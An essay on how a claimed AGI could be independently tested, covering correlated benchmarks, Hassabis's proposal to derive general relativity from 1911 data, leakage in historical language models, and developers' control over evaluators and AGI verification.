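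For example, half of all optimised systems may have practised a puzzle format that all ten tests use. These systems pass each test 95 percent of the time, and the other half pass 25 percent of the time, so the average is still 60 percent. The chance that an optimised system passes all ten is 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.25¹⁰, or about 30 percent. The chance for a general system is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Ten passes therefore only double the odds that a system is general. Further tests in the same format would add almost no evidence, because they cannot distinguish a general system from one that has practised the format. One test in a format that no system has practised could add far more.

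Reynolds points out that tests can also share a weakness through common data or related models. If the same developer's models write the tasks, play the customers and grade the answers, a shared tendency may favour one kind of system at every stage. Evaluators could use their narrowly trained models to measure this problem. If the models that pass one test also tend to pass the others, the evaluators should count the tests as a group rather than individually.

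The calculation also assumes only two kinds of system. A system with broad but incomplete ability might pass 80 percent of the time, so a pass does little to distinguish it from a general system.

### Relativity from the physics of 1911

A test that an optimised system could rarely pass would be more useful than many ordinary tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in India in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said a system that could do this would be AGI.

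The test is attractive because the training data could not contain the answer, but examiners would know it. It also targets creativity, which other tests tend to leave out. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI to coincide with "true creativity", including the ability to ask the right scientific questions. Burnell and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, doubt that anyone can isolate creativity and measure it objectively, and they don't include it among their ten faculties.

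In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) explains why general relativity is a good choice. Einstein had too little experimental data to find the theory by looking for patterns, so he had to come up with new premises. Zahavy thinks current language models could work out the consequences of those premises but could not have formed them. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 don't settle whether models can form such premises, because someone had already stated each problem.

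Several groups have built models from old texts, and their experience shows how hard the test would be to run. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, which is very little by current standards. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 43 percent of an easy set of school science questions correctly, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters answered 77 percent. A model that struggles with school science will not discover general relativity, even if the method used to build it is sound.

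More text exists, but much of it is in poor condition. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained on texts from before 1931. They found that models learned 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary computer transcriptions of old pages as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. They estimate that they could gather more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Their texts are mainly in English, but Einstein published in German.

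Later knowledge also gets into the training data. Although its data should end in 1930, talkie has learned about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated documents, or from introductions and footnotes that editors added later. Newer transcription software also sometimes inserts modern facts. A single later footnote about curved space could invalidate the result of the 1911 test.

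Teaching the model to hold a conversation creates another leak, because developers normally use modern examples. Levine and colleagues took their examples from sources such as old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but used a modern Claude model to judge the answers. Luo and colleagues were stricter and accepted an answer only if every word came from the historical source or a short list of function words such as "the".

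Examiners would also have to decide how much help to allow. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises a report in *Nature* on an attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla, whose model learned only from texts written before 1900. Hla described experiments to the model and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which contains one of the main ideas behind general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which comes close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, however, and imitated the language of old physics without following the argument. If it had succeeded, critics could reasonably have asked how much of the discovery was in the question. (Einstein published the idea behind the lift in 1907, so a model with data up to 1911 could legitimately know it.)

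Even in a perfect version of the test, a pass would be much stronger evidence than a failure. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that matching Einstein would indicate superintelligence, well beyond AGI. Suppose a system with ordinary human generality had a 2 percent chance of passing, which is generous, and an optimised one had a 0.1 percent chance. A pass would multiply the odds that the system was general rather than optimised by 20, but a failure would reduce them by only about 2 percent. A pass would also be evidence about the training method, and would not show that a particular commercial model, trained on the modern web, had the same ability.

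Easier versions could be more useful now. Levine and colleagues gave their historical models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models solved a small share of the problems, all with one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. One model received a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and correctly changed a plus sign to a minus to decode it. Larger models did slightly better, so this test can detect gradual progress. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. Comparing the two helps separate limits caused by the old data from limits caused by the model's design or size.

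### Leaks, strict pass marks and disputed definitions

Secret tests soon leak when people use them, especially if the questions pass through a developer's servers. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and suggest adding new questions every month or generating them during the test. Evaluators could also repeat a few old questions alongside new ones of the same difficulty. If a system does much better on the old questions, they have probably leaked. The safest method is to run the model on computers that the developer does not control, but the developer would then have to hand over the model, one of its most valuable possessions.

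Stricter pass rules make an evaluation more likely to miss a general system. If such a system passes each of ten tests 95 percent of the time, and the results are independent, it passes all ten only 60 percent of the time. Requiring eight passes instead raises this to 99 percent. But an optimised system that passes each test 60 percent of the time would then meet the requirement 17 percent of the time, up from 0.6 percent. The lower pass mark would also admit a system that always fails both memory tests but passes the other eight. Evaluators can reduce this trade-off by repeating failed tests with new questions, since a system that failed by chance will usually pass the second time, while one with a real weakness will fail again.

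Evaluators can set a separate pass mark for each definition of AGI before the test and publish whether the system met each one. No test design can settle what AGI means, but with these results, people who disagree about the definition could at least agree on what the system did.

### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

Independent evaluators would be best placed to run such a test, but they depend on developers for access and sometimes for funding. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how this dependence can cause problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems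 and solutions. An agreement had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the funding until the day of the o3 announcement, and most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding.

OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no evidence that it trained on them. Epoch AI also kept some problems back to check the score. Outsiders still had to take the result on trust at first, which an independent test should make unnecessary.

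OpenAI has since given some evaluators much deeper access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. They are studying safety, but a thorough evaluation of AGI would need similar access, for example to training data that could show how much a model had been trained on similar tasks.

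Critics consider the terms too restrictive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves the members of many of the teams and can choose which staff they talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

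Some of the terms do protect the assessors' independence. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An AGI evaluation could also let assessors report refusals, so that readers would know which checks the developer had prevented.

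Competitors have the skills to test each other's models and no wish to flatter them, but they have a motive to find fault. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a deal between the two companies reached the contract stage and then collapsed. Sarma and colleagues want governments and charities to pay for permanent evaluation outside the leading laboratories, by groups such as METR and Epoch AI or public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators would then depend less on developers' money, but they would still need developers to grant access or a law to require it.

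### Who verifies a declaration of AGI

A commercial contract briefly gave outside experts this role. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. A lot of money was at stake, because some of Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to last only until AGI.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to press reports from December 2024, the companies had privately agreed that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. That threshold is easier to check than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it measures commercial value, so a narrow product with enough customers could meet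 it and a generally intelligent system that the company gave away might not.

The panel had one clear advantage over a company's own announcement, which was that OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft stood to lose, so each had a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case. But the panel would have acted only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could have rejected a false declaration, but it would not have examined a system that OpenAI hadn't recognised or announced as AGI.

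The provision no longer appears to be in force. OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed, but they amended the agreement two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run until 2032. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer an independent panel or any duty for OpenAI to announce AGI. The agreement therefore no longer required anyone to check Brockman's claim when he said in September that he thought AGI had arrived.
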